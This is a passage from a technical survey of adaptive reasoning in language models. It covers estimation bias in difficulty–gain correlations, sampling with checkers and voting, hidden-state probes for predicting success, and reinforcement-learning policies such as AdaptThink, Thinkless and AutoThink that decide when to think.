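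If a question gets an unlucky set of no-think answers, its estimated p_N is too low, which makes both its difficulty and its gain from thinking look larger than they are. A lucky set makes both look smaller. With K answers per question, this shared error adds the average of p_N(1 − p_N)/K over the questions to the covariance between estimated difficulty and estimated gain. If think-mode answers define difficulty instead, an unlucky set of them makes the question look harder but the gain look smaller, which lowers the covariance by the average of p_T(1 − p_T)/K.

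The bias alone can create a strong correlation. If every question on a benchmark has a success rate of 0.5 in both modes, all the questions are equally hard and none gains from reasoning. Yet with the same number of answers in each mode, the expected correlation between estimated difficulty and estimated gain is about +0.71 if no-think answers define difficulty, and −0.71 if think-mode answers do. Taking more samples doesn't weaken this correlation, because the questions have no real differences. On a real benchmark, more samples do reduce the bias.

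Estimating difficulty from one set of answers and gain from another keeps the errors unrelated, so the covariance is right on average. Splitting the existing answers into two halves achieves this without extra sampling, but makes the estimates noisier. This noise pulls the correlation toward zero but doesn't systematically change its sign.

Choosing questions by their measured gain causes a similar problem, because some measured gains are high partly by luck. He, Wen and colleagues checked for this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repair tasks. Choosing tasks by weight times gain led to fewer weighted failures than choosing the hardest tasks. The reduction was 33.8 percent when they chose and scored on the same half of the results, but 27.2 percent when they scored on the other half, so about a fifth of the apparent advantage was an artifact of using the same results for both.

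Testing think mode only on questions the model has just failed has the same flaw. If the model's no-think success rate on a question is 0.5, a second no-think attempt would succeed after half of the failures. Showing that thinking helped therefore requires comparing it with a second no-think attempt.

### Sampling several answers

Another way to spend computation is to sample several answers and pick one. If the answers are independent, the success rate p of a single answer determines the gain, so one can calculate exactly how the gain depends on difficulty.

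Assume first that a perfect checker can recognize a right answer, as a complete set of tests might for a short program. With k samples the model fails only if all k are wrong, so the gain over one sample is

1 − (1 − p)^k − p.

The gain is zero at p = 0, where no number of samples helps, and at p = 1, where the first sample is enough. With k samples, the gain peaks at p = 1 − k^(−1/(k−1)), which is 0.5 for two samples and about 0.26 for eight. At the peak for eight samples, the success rate rises from 0.26 to 0.91.

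The next sample is also most valuable on questions of medium difficulty. If each sample succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first K samples fail and the next one succeeds is p(1 − p)^K. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) uses this quantity to divide samples between questions. It peaks at p = 1/(K + 1), so a second sample helps most on a question with a success rate of one half, and a third helps most at a rate of one third. As the budget grows, harder questions become worth sampling, but impossible ones never do because p = 0.

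*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) proves a continuous version of this. It defines a question's hardness H so that one answer fails with probability e^(−1/H). For a hard question, H is close to 1/p, the average number of attempts needed to get a right answer. The marginal gain from sampling peaks where H equals the number of samples. A question four times harder than that still offers 53 percent of the peak gain, while one four times easier offers only 20 percent. When in doubt, it is therefore better to use the next sample on a question that is somewhat too hard than on one that is too easy by the same factor.

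Real checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f, and the model stops at the first accepted answer. If each attempt is right with probability p, the success rate with unlimited attempts is p / (p + (1 − p)f). For p = 0.05 and f = 0.1 that is 34 percent, compared with 100 percent for a perfect checker. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) extends the point to dividing attempts among questions, and finds that once the checker accepts too many wrong answers, a clever division is no better than taking the questions in turn.

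Without a checker, the usual method is a majority vote. With three samples, at least two have to be right, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. The gain over a single sample is

3p² − 2p³ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is negative whenever p is between 0 and 0.5. The same success rate can therefore call for more samples if there is a checker and fewer if there isn't:

| Success rate of one answer | Gain from 8 samples and a perfect checker | Gain from a majority vote of 3 |
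|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| 0.10 | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| 0.26 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The formula for the vote counts three different answers as a failure. If the wrong answers never agree with each other and the model breaks ties at random, the gain is p²(1 − p), which is never negative. Voting lowers accuracy when the model keeps making the same mistake.

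Sampling with a checker also helps less when a model repeats its mistakes. If the model misreads a question the same way every time, its eighth attempt is much less likely to succeed than the formula for independent answers predicts. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* therefore uses the formula only to rank questions, not to predict how many the model will solve.

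## Probes that read difficulty from hidden states

Sampling eight answers to decide whether to use one long chain of thought on a question would usually take more compute than generating the chain. Researchers therefore do the sampling once, on a set of training questions, and train a probe to predict the result for new questions from the model's hidden states. A probe is a small classifier or regression that leaves the model unchanged, and a linear probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per question.

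### Building a probe

Lugoloobi and colleagues built their probes in the usual way, for mathematics and programming questions. They first labeled each question by sampling answers to it. One kind of label was the success rate, calculated from 50 answers for the small Qwen models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B. Another was whether the most common of 5 answers was right.

They then ran the model over each question without letting it write anything, and saved its hidden states. The software wraps every question in a fixed template, so the same few tokens always follow the question. These tokens close the user's message and open the reply. They are suitable for probing because any difference in their hidden states from one question to another must come from the questions.

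A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight and adds up the results, which gives w·h. To predict success rates, Lugoloobi and colleagues chose the weights that minimize

Σ (w·hᵢ − ŝᵢ)² + α Σ wⱼ²,

where ŝᵢ is the measured success rate on training question i. The first sum penalizes wrong predictions and the second penalizes large weights. Without the second, a probe with thousands of weights and only 598 AIME problems to learn from could fit every label exactly, sampling noise included, and be useless on new problems. For yes/no labels they used logistic regression, which converts w·h into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)). They also tried a nonlinear probe, a tiny neural network with 256 units between input and output.

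Nobody knows in advance which layer and token will give the best probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore trained a separate linear probe for every combination, kept the one that scored best on a set of validation questions, and tested it once on a third set. The third set matters because the best validation score is partly due to luck. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the selected probe on MATH had an AUROC of 0.891 on the validation questions and 0.846 on the third set.

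The last step turns a prediction into a decision. The simplest rule is a threshold: if the predicted success rate of the cheap option is below some value τ, use the expensive one. With more than two options, each can have its own probe, and the selector picks the option i with the largest

p̂ᵢ − λcᵢ,

where p̂ᵢ is the predicted chance of success and cᵢ the option's average cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A larger λ favors cheaper options.

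### How well a probe predicts success

To compare difficulty for students with difficulty for the model, Lugoloobi and colleagues used the AMC competition problems, with 640 for training and 2,975 for testing. They set the probes against two baselines that use no hidden states. One counts the words in the question. The other, TF-IDF, describes a question by how often each word occurs in it, giving more weight to rare words, and fits a linear model to that. The table gives Spearman's correlation between prediction and label:

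| What is predicted | Linear probe | TF-IDF | Word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students, from any model's hidden states | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Success rate of Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Success rate of GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| The same, medium effort | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| The same, high effort | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

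The probes beat both baselines in every row. They also do worse as GPT-OSS-20B reasons more, and the nonlinear probe does worse still, with a correlation of only 0.11 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes the success signal harder to extract from the hidden states. But the score for TF-IDF, which doesn't use hidden states, fell from 0.42 to 0.25, a proportionally larger drop than the probe's. Much of the decline therefore probably comes from the success rates being predicted. By majority vote over five samples, the model solves 60 percent of these problems at low effort and 84 percent at high effort. Success rates are then clustered near 1, and with only five samples per question, much of their order is due to chance.

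For yes/no labels, the headline result is that the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent. The nonlinear probe recovered most of the loss, with 0.76 at high effort. These figures are averages over three test sets of very different sizes:

| Test set | Linear, low effort | Linear, high effort | Nonlinear, high effort |
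|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 problems) | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

The AUROC does not fall on MATH. About four fifths of the drop in the average comes from AIME 2025, where the model solved 28 of the 30 problems at high effort. The AUROC there compares the two missed problems with the 28 solved ones, so the probe's ranking of each missed problem determines half of the score. The nonlinear probe's recovery comes entirely from ranking those two problems better, since it did worse than the linear probe on the other two sets.

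The AMC problems are much better evidence of a decline because there are nearly three thousand of them. On these problems, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and TF-IDF's fell from 0.69 to 0.63. Both lost about a third of their margin over random guessing, which again suggests that the failures remaining at high effort are harder to predict from any features.

How well a probe works also depends on how the model was trained. On MATH, probes reached an AUROC of about 0.84 for the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.74 for the version that DeepSeek trained on long chains of thought. This is a problem because models trained this way most need a selector.

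### Saving money with the predictions

Lugoloobi and colleagues then used the probes to choose among five options for each MATH problem: two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of effort. They priced the tokens at the rates of Fireworks AI, which rents out computing for such models. Each option generated five answers per problem and returned the most common one.

| Option | Accuracy (%) | Cost ($) |
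|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7 | 3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6 | 4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4 | 11.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.4 | 18.43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0 | 40.00 |
| Probe selector, λ = 0.4 | 90.9 | 8.29 |
| Probe selector, λ = 0.1 | 92.1 | 12.56 |

The claim that probes cut costs by up to 70 percent at equal accuracy comes from the last row, which compares the selector with high effort on every problem. High effort is poor value here, because medium effort on every problem costs 71 percent less and loses only 0.6 points, without a probe. The selector sent just 1 percent of the problems to high effort, so most of its saving comes from avoiding that setting.

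The probes do improve on random selection. Sending problems to low or medium effort at random, in the proportion that costs $8.29, would give about 89.2 percent accuracy. The selector reached 90.9 percent at the same cost, a gain of about 1.6 points.

On AIME 2025, the selector matched the 93.3 percent scored at high effort for about a third less money, but this was on only 30 problems and with the best of several λ values. Selection had little to add on GSM8K, where the small Qwen model alone scored 94.5 percent, slightly more than GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, at a fifth of the cost.

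### Half the budget for the hardest questions

A selector that predicts success still needs a rule for the questions the model will probably fail. *DiffAdapt* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cuts the budget for those questions.

Liu and colleagues start with entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If token j has probability p_j, the entropy is −Σ p_j log p_j, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible. They took 300 problems from each difficulty level of DeepMath-103K, sampled ten answers to each, and averaged the entropy over all the tokens in an answer. The average follows a U-shaped curve as the difficulty rating rises, since it is high on easy problems, 22 to 25 percent lower on medium ones, and high again on hard ones.

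High entropy on hard problems is expected, since the model often gets them wrong. Liu and colleagues interpret the high entropy on easy problems as overthinking, in which the model explores alternatives it does not need. It may instead arise because an easy solution can be worded in many equally good ways, and token entropy does not distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the answer.

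They combined entropy and success rate into three labels. For Qwen3-4B, the rule is:

- Normal: a success rate of at least 0.88 and an average entropy of at most 0.32.
- Hard: a success rate below 0.65.
- Easy: everything else.

The names are misleading. A problem that the model solves ten times out of ten with low entropy counts as Normal, while one it solves seven times out of ten counts as Easy. A small nonlinear probe learns to predict the label from the last layer's hidden state once the model has read the question, and each label has its own way of answering:

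| Label | How the reply begins | Temperature | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A remark that the problem looks straightforward, after which the reasoning section closes | 0.5 | 40% of the maximum |
| Normal | A promise to work in clear steps, with the reasoning section left open | 0.8 | 100% |
| Hard | A plan to outline the main method and save resources, with the section left open | 0.4 | 50% |

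Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a lower value favors the likeliest tokens. The Easy strategy is in effect no-think mode.

DiffAdapt departs from the difficulty assumption by giving the full limit to a middle group of questions and half of it to the hardest, on the grounds that the model will usually fail the hardest ones however long it reasons. The ceiling D ≤ p_T supports this for questions with a think-mode success rate near zero, but the threshold for the Hard label is much higher, at 0.65. A problem that the model solves six times out of ten after a long chain therefore also gets the Hard label, although the ceiling allows a gain of up to 0.6.

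Liu and colleagues' own results show the risk. When they ran each strategy on every problem with Qwen3-4B, the Normal strategy solved 60.0 percent of AIME 2024 and the Hard strategy solved 46.7 percent. On AIME 2025, the scores were 53.3 and 40.0 percent. The difference is only four problems out of 30 on each test, and the strategies differ in prompt and temperature as well as token limit. Still, these results don't support the idea that hard problems gain nothing from more tokens.

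On GPQA, by contrast, the Easy strategy scored 46.5 percent with about 810 tokens per question, Hard 48.0 percent with 2,950, and Normal 50.5 percent with 3,020. Normal scored four points higher than Easy but used nearly four times as many tokens. Liu and colleagues report DiffAdapt's GPQA result only as part of an average over three benchmarks outside its mathematical training data. DiffAdapt beat every fixed strategy on that average. On one of the three, the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, it improved on the fixed baseline by 2 to 7 points with two DeepSeek models.

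Across eight benchmarks, DiffAdapt used 22.4 percent fewer tokens than the Normal strategy with Qwen3-4B, and about 10 percent fewer with two other models, at similar or better accuracy. The setup favors DiffAdapt slightly in two ways. Liu and colleagues set the maximum number of tokens separately for each benchmark (1,500 on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME for Qwen3-4B), so part of the adjustment to difficulty comes from knowing which benchmark a question belongs to. They also tuned the temperatures and limits on MATH-500, one of the eight benchmarks.

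The exact thresholds seem to have little effect on accuracy. When Liu and colleagues used the DeepSeek models' thresholds on Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was 71.2 percent, compared with 70.9 percent with the original thresholds. Replacing the nonlinear probe with a linear one lowered accuracy by about three points.

### Predicting agreement instead of success

All the labels so far require the right answer to every training question. *Adaptive Thinking* (Li, Hou and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents Sonata, a method that instead predicts self-consistency, the agreement among several chains of thought for the same question. A small adapter reads the last layer's hidden states as the model processes the question. If it predicts low agreement, the model gets a larger reasoning budget. DART, by Lee and colleagues, makes a similar decision by sampling two answers and comparing them, and Sonata is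 meant to do so without sampling any.

Li, Hou and colleagues report 20 to 60 percent fewer thinking tokens at the same accuracy, or up to 2 percent higher accuracy with the same number of tokens, on models from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-235B. In the version of the abstract on Apple's website, the figures are 20 to 80 percent and up to 5 percent, for a somewhat different list of models and benchmarks. Ranges like these depend heavily on how many easy questions a test contains.

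Agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, whether or not they are right. If the model gives answer v with probability q_v, two samples agree with probability Σ q_v². Suppose the model is right half the time on each of two questions. On the first, its wrong answers are all the same, so two samples agree half the time. On the second, its wrong answers are all different, so two samples agree about a quarter of the time. A selector based on agreement would give the second question a larger budget, even though the two are equally difficult.

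The method can fail in two ways. If a model keeps giving the seven-crossing solution to the altered river puzzle, its answers agree perfectly and it gets a small reasoning budget, even though carefully rereading what the puzzle says about the boat would correct the answer. If a model is guessing the name of an obscure mayor, it gives a different name each time and gets a large budget that cannot help. Li, Hou and colleagues found that questions with low agreement tend to need longer reasoning, which suggests that neither case dominates the benchmarks they used.

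### What the probe is reading

A probe can predict success for reasons unrelated to how the model will solve the problem. Models fail more often on long questions and questions with unusual words, and the hidden states encode both length and word choice. On MATH, word count alone predicts Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's success with an AUROC of 0.70, and TF-IDF reaches 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the linear probe. The hidden states therefore add some predictive information beyond these text features, but much less than the 0.84 suggests on its own.

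Mixing benchmarks makes the problem much worse. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish three kinds of reasoning: deduction, generalizing from examples, and finding the best explanation. The probes were 100 percent accurate, but each kind of question came from its own benchmark, with its own vocabulary and number of answer options, so a probe that detected only the benchmark would have scored just as well. Accuracy fell to chance after they removed from the hidden states everything a linear model could predict from the benchmark's name, the number of options and the length of the response.

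Because the benchmark's name was identical to the label, that control removed both, along with any real trace of a reasoning type. Sahoo and colleagues concede that this may discard genuine signal. The experiment therefore shows that the 100 percent result was not evidence for separate kinds of reasoning inside the model, but it does not rule them out.

Their probes did not predict difficulty, but probes that do can have the same problem. Suppose a researcher pools equal numbers of GSM8K questions, of which the model solves 95 percent, and AIME questions, of which it solves 40 percent. A probe that detects only which benchmark a question comes from will have an AUROC of about 0.81, even though it cannot distinguish between questions on the same benchmark. Lugoloobi and colleagues avoided this by scoring each benchmark separately. They also tested probes on benchmarks other than the ones used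 for training, with uneven results. At medium reasoning effort, a probe trained on GSM8K predicted GPT-OSS-20B's success on MATH with an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for one trained on MATH itself.

Even within one benchmark, a probe may detect little more than a few visible features of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested for this with logic puzzles whose difficulty is easy to describe. The model, Ouro-RLTT, unusually runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin's main probe reads the hidden states over the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, a little later than a mode selector would. On a first set of puzzles, it predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens.

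Kirin then recorded six facts about each of 1,164 new puzzles, including its length, the number of rules and the number of steps in the proof. A baseline combining these facts with token confidence had an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states alone had 0.683. Combining everything gave 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline (95 percent interval −0.006 to 0.109). The baseline is somewhat stronger than a fair comparison would allow, because one of the six facts was the correct option, which no selector could know. Even so, most of the first probe's apparent advantage disappeared once the baseline included difficulty.

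Some of the probe's signal reflects something other than difficulty, because when given a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, it scored the right one higher 74 percent of the time. That part of the signal can't help choose a mode beforehand, since both answers start from the same question and so from the same hidden state. At the last token of the question, where a mode selector would read the hidden state, adding it to the six facts raised AUROC by only 0.026, with an interval that includes zero.

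Kirin also tried to allocate computation using such a probe. Ouro-RLTT can stop after one to four passes through its layers, and a probe on the question predicted how many passes each puzzle would need. Allocating passes this way did not clearly beat randomly assigning the same mix of passes at any of 19 compute budgets. With only 50 test puzzles, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

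### Choosing between think and no-think mode

The most direct test of a probe as a mode selector is by Tan, He and colleagues (2025) in *The Zero-Step Thinking*. They took a nonlinear probe that other researchers had trained to check intermediate answers during a chain of thought, and applied it at the start instead. The software inserts a single made-up thought, that the thinking is finished, and closes the reasoning section. The probe then reads the last hidden state and estimates the chance that an immediate answer would be right. If the estimate is above a threshold, the model answers immediately; otherwise, it reasons first.

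The table compares the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a random mix, which sends questions to think mode by chance at the same token cost as the probe. The last column follows from Tan and colleagues' accuracies and token counts:

| Benchmark | Always think (%) | Never think (%) | Probe (%) | Random mix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 87.6 | 91.6 | 91.3 |
| MATH-500 | 93.0 | 78.0 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
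| GPQA | 47.5 | 19.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |

On these three benchmarks the probe is within half a point of random choice, even though Tan and colleagues favored it by picking its thresholds by hand after seeing the results. On AIME 2025 it scored 46.7 percent, compared with about 36 for the mix, but that is a difference of at most three problems. Over a range of thresholds, Tan and colleagues found that every method they tried beat random choice with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the 7-billion-parameter model, even the best method, which was this probe, sometimes did worse than random choice.

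One reason is that the same probe estimate can correspond to different accuracy on different benchmarks. With the 7B model, the estimates differed from the true accuracy of immediate answers by an average of 13 percentage points on MATH-500 and 53 points on GPQA. The probe was trained on mathematics problems, and a threshold that suits those is close to meaningless on GPQA's graduate-level science questions.

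The 32-billion-parameter model's immediate answers on MATH-500 were as accurate as its reasoned ones and slightly longer, at 3,550 tokens compared with 3,462. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model started reasoning again after the software had closed the thinking section.

### Success in one mode and the gain between two

Better training data might fix a miscalibrated probe, but even a perfect prediction of the no-think success rate wouldn't determine how much thinking helps. If that rate is 0.3, thinking can change it by anything from −0.3 to +0.7. Two questions with this rate get the same score from the probe, even if the model always solves one and never solves the other when it reasons.

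On MATH, GPT-OSS-20B gets 13.4 percent of problems wrong at low effort and 8.0 percent at high effort. A perfect probe for low-effort failure would send high effort every problem that more reasoning can fix, which is useful when low effort already solves most problems. But if high effort also solves everything that low effort does, about 60 percent of the problems sent would still come out wrong. An accurate prediction of low-effort success can't distinguish these from the other 40 percent. To do that, a selector also needs an estimate of success at high effort, for example from a second probe that it can compare with the first.

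## Policies trained to choose between thinking and answering

One way to estimate success in think mode is to train a second probe. Another is to use reinforcement learning, where the model can answer each training question several times in both modes while a program counts the correct answers. This training produces a think/no-think policy, a model whose first token determines whether it reasons, so it doesn't need a separate classifier.

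### AdaptThink's bonus for skipping thought

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, start from a goal with a condition attached. The model should use no-think mode as often as possible, provided that its average accuracy doesn't fall below that of the original model, which always thinks. They convert the condition into a term with a weight w, so that training maximizes

share of no-think answers + w × (accuracy − original accuracy).

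Dividing by w doesn't change which policy is best. It leaves a bonus of δ = 1/w for each no-think answer, and an answer y to question x scores

A(x, y) = δ·[y is a no-think answer] + R(x, y) − p_ref(x).

The bracket is 1 for a no-think answer and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. p_ref is the original model's success rate on the question, estimated from 16 answers before training. In the main experiments δ is 0.05. If p_ref is 0.75, a right answer scores +0.30 in no-think mode and +0.25 in think mode, and a wrong answer scores −0.70 in no-think mode and −0.75 in think mode.

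The original model almost never closes its reasoning section immediately, so it would produce almost no direct answers to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore force the first token, using the closing marker half the time and a common opening word such as "Alright" the other half. The model writes the rest. Training then reweights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the forced scheme, a technique called importance sampling.

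Forcing the first token also guards against mode collapse, in which a policy comes to use one mode for nearly every question. A collapsed policy no longer samples the other mode, so it gets no training signal from that mode even when it would do better. When Zhang and colleagues ran plain GRPO without forced sampling, no-think answers never appeared. The average answer length on MATH-500 fell to about 3,500 tokens and then rose again, while with AdaptThink it fell below 2,000.

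### When the bonus favors a direct answer

Averaged over many answers to one question, the two modes score

no-think: p_N + δ − p_ref  think: p_T − p_ref.

According to Zhang and colleagues, training makes a direct answer more likely only if the no-think average is above zero and above the think average. That gives two conditions:

p_N + δ > p_ref and p_N + δ > p_T.

At the start of training, the two conditions are nearly the same because the original model always thinks. If training later raises p_T above p_ref, the second condition becomes the stricter one. Since p_ref is subtracted from both modes' averages, it cancels when the modes are compared, so only the second condition would matter if there were no limits on the size of each update.

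In terms of gain, the second condition is D < δ. With δ at 0.05, the reward favors thinking only if thinking raises the success rate by more than 5 percentage points.

The training signal is therefore the gain from reasoning, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as difficulty and take a small gap between the modes to mean that a problem is simple. The gap is also small when the model never solves the problem in any mode. All three rates are then zero, and a direct answer still scores δ more than a reasoned one. The reward therefore favors not thinking on the hardest questions, which is the opposite of what the difficulty assumption implies.

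AdaptThink's bonus is also a crude incentive to skip thinking, because δ is the same however many tokens a direct answer saves. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a direct answer saves about 400 tokens on a GSM8K question and 8,400 on an AIME problem, so the bonus per token saved is about twenty times as large for the GSM8K question.

### Guessing the gain from the prompt

On a new question, the trained model can't compare the outcomes of thinking and answering directly. It has to choose its first token from the prompt alone, using whatever features went with a large gain from thinking in training. Zhang and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems that most later methods also use. If problems with olympiad-style wording tended to gain from thinking in that set, the policy may learn to think whenever it sees such wording. It would then be using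 difficulty as a proxy for gain, even though difficulty isn't part of the reward.

On MATH-500, the two explanations predict the same behavior. AdaptThink chooses to think more often at higher difficulty levels, but Zhang and colleagues found in a pilot study that the gain from thinking also rose with difficulty level.

Results on AIME give slight evidence about whether the decision to think follows difficulty or the gain from thinking. The problems are harder for the 1.5-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion one, yet after training the smaller model thinks on 60 percent of them and the larger on 94 percent. This fits a signal based on gain, since thinking originally added 15 points for the smaller model and 29 for the larger. The comparison is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues selected the smaller model after 300 training steps and the larger after 150.

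Ordinary fine-tuning on labels from the same comparison of success rates worked much worse. For each training problem, Zhang and colleagues trained the model to imitate correct no-think answers if it succeeded at least as often without thinking, and correct think-mode answers otherwise. The 1.5B model then thought more often on the easier benchmark, on 91 percent of GSM8K questions compared with 79 percent of AIME problems, and lost 5.1 points of accuracy on average. Correct labels for the training questions evidently don't guarantee that the model will choose well on new ones.

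The reinforcement-learning version generalized better, even outside mathematics. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, both AdaptThink models answered about 16 percent of questions without thinking. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points for the 1.5B model and 0.2 points for the 7B model, while token use fell by 39 and 32 percent, respectively.

### The size of the bonus

Zhang and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with six values of δ. Changes are relative to the original model in think mode, averaged over the three benchmarks:

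| δ | Thinking rate, GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6 | 50.0 | 99.8 | +5.5 | −32.8 |
| 0.01 | 44.4 | 33.0 | 80.2 | +2.8 | −36.1 |
| 0.02 | 24.3 | 37.4 | 78.7 | +2.9 | −38.6 |
| 0.05 | 13.1 | 23.2 | 59.6 | +2.4 | −53.0 |
| 0.075 | 28.2 | 15.8 | 35.8 | +1.2 | −52.4 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 9.6 | 16.5 | −0.5 | −64.5 |

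A larger bonus generally leads to less thinking and lower accuracy, though the GSM8K results vary too much for small changes to be meaningful. At δ = 0.1, accuracy falls below the original model's, so the policy violates the method's starting condition. Enforcing that condition would require adjusting w during training until the policy met it, but Zhang and colleagues keep w fixed.

With no bonus, the model still answers half of MATH-500 directly and reaches its highest accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that no-think mode may have an inherent advantage on fairly simple problems. The accuracy figures also reflect whatever the model learned about answering, so they don't measure only how well it chooses when to think.

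Training seems to have changed the no-think answers too. In the last row (δ = 0.1), the model thinks on only 16.5 percent of AIME attempts but averages 5,301 tokens. Even if every chain of thought ran to the limit of about 16,000 tokens, the no-think answers would have to average over 3,100, compared with 2,190 before training. At δ = 0.05, Zhang and colleagues found words such as "Wait" in 4.2 percent of the 7B model's no-think answers, up from 0.9 percent. They suggest giving such answers no reward.

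### Thinkless and the collapse into one mode

*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) trains a model to begin every reply with one of two control tokens, one for a short answer and one for a long one. The base model is the same 1.5B DeepSeek model. For each question, it first learns to imitate a long answer from DeepSeek-R1 and a short one from a small Qwen mathematics model. Both tokens are then about equally likely, so reinforcement learning can begin without forced sampling.

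A right short answer earns 1, a right long answer earns 1 − γ for some γ between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer of either kind earns −1. The expected rewards are

short: 2p_N − 1  long: (2 − γ)p_T − 1,

so the short answer wins when D < (γ/2)·p_T. With γ at 0.2, thinking has to add more than a tenth of the success rate it reaches. When neither mode ever succeeds, both expected rewards are −1, and training has no preference.

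Plain GRPO collapsed with this setup. It divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length, so that long answers don't outweigh short ones. The control token is one token in that average, so it has a weight of about 1/500 in a 500-token answer and about 1/10,000 in a 10,000-token answer. The model therefore learns about choosing short answers twenty times faster than about choosing long ones. Within 120 steps, fewer than ten of the 1,024 answers sampled per step were long.

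Fang and colleagues fix this by separating the two losses. The answer's tokens keep their average, while the control token gets a constant weight α, whatever the length:

α × (control-token loss) + (average loss over the answer's tokens).

Fang and colleagues deliberately set the weight α to a small value, 1/1,000. Short answers improve during training, and with α at 0.5 the policy assigned questions to long reasoning before it had time to learn to answer them briefly. The researchers warn that the method then degenerates into a classifier based on initial accuracy. With the smaller weight, the share of long answers rises at first, because they start out more accurate, and falls later as short answers catch up.

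| Benchmark | Original accuracy (%) | Original tokens | Thinkless accuracy (%) | Thinkless tokens | Thinking rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5 | 1,919 | 84.2 | 624 | 13 |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8 | 3,029 | 94.6 | 1,144 | 26 |
| MATH-500 | 86.1 | 5,675 | 81.8 | 2,555 | 52 |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0 | 18,063 | 27.3 | 7,099 | 100 |

On AIME, the model thinks on every question and still uses 61 percent fewer tokens, entirely because training also shortened its reasoning chains. On MATH-500, where the policy splits the questions almost evenly between thinking and answering directly, the model loses more than four points.

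Fang and colleagues also tried a router, a separate 7B model that estimates each question's difficulty. It sent only 47 percent of the AIME problems to think mode, and accuracy on AIME was 16.7 percent. They attribute this to the router having little information about the model it was routing for.

### AutoThink's staged rewards

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, found that adding three dots after the marker that opens the reasoning section makes DeepSeek's 1.5B model, without further training, sometimes close the section at once and sometimes reason at length. Which it does has no visible relation to the question's difficulty. The dots barely change the average length of the 7B model's responses.

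Their method, AutoThink, uses four rewards: +2 for a right direct answer, +1 for a right answer after thinking, 0 for a wrong answer after thinking and −1 for a wrong direct answer. The expected reward is 3p_N − 1 without thinking and p_T with it, so a direct answer wins when

D < 2p_N − 1.

This threshold depends heavily on difficulty. If thinking doesn't change the success rate, the reward favors a direct answer when that rate is above one half and thinking when it is below. On an impossible question, thinking scores a full point higher because it avoids the penalty for a wrong direct answer. On an easy question, the reward can favor a direct answer even when thinking would improve accuracy, as when the model is right 70 percent of the time directly and always right after thinking.

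| Method | The reward favors a direct answer when | If neither mode ever succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink | D < δ | Direct answer |
| Thinkless | D < (γ/2)·p_T | No preference |
| AutoThink | D < 2p_N − 1 | Thinking |

All three go by the name of adaptive reasoning, and they disagree about what to do with a hopeless question.

When trained with these rewards from the start, AutoThink's policy collapsed into always thinking. This is unsurprising because thinking earned a higher average reward under the formula. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the untrained 1.5B model scored 37.5 percent without thinking and 48.6 percent with it, which gives average rewards of about 0.13 and 0.49. When Tu and colleagues added a reward for brevity, the policy stopped thinking altogether.

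They therefore train in three stages. The first lowers the rewards for a mode once it accounts for more than half of a batch. If three quarters of the answers involve thinking, a correct answer with thinking earns 0.5 instead of 1, and an incorrect one earns −0.5 instead of 0. The second stage uses the four original rewards with a longer token limit. The third slightly lowers the reward for long correct answers and raises it for long incorrect ones, to encourage the model to keep working on problems it hasn't solved.

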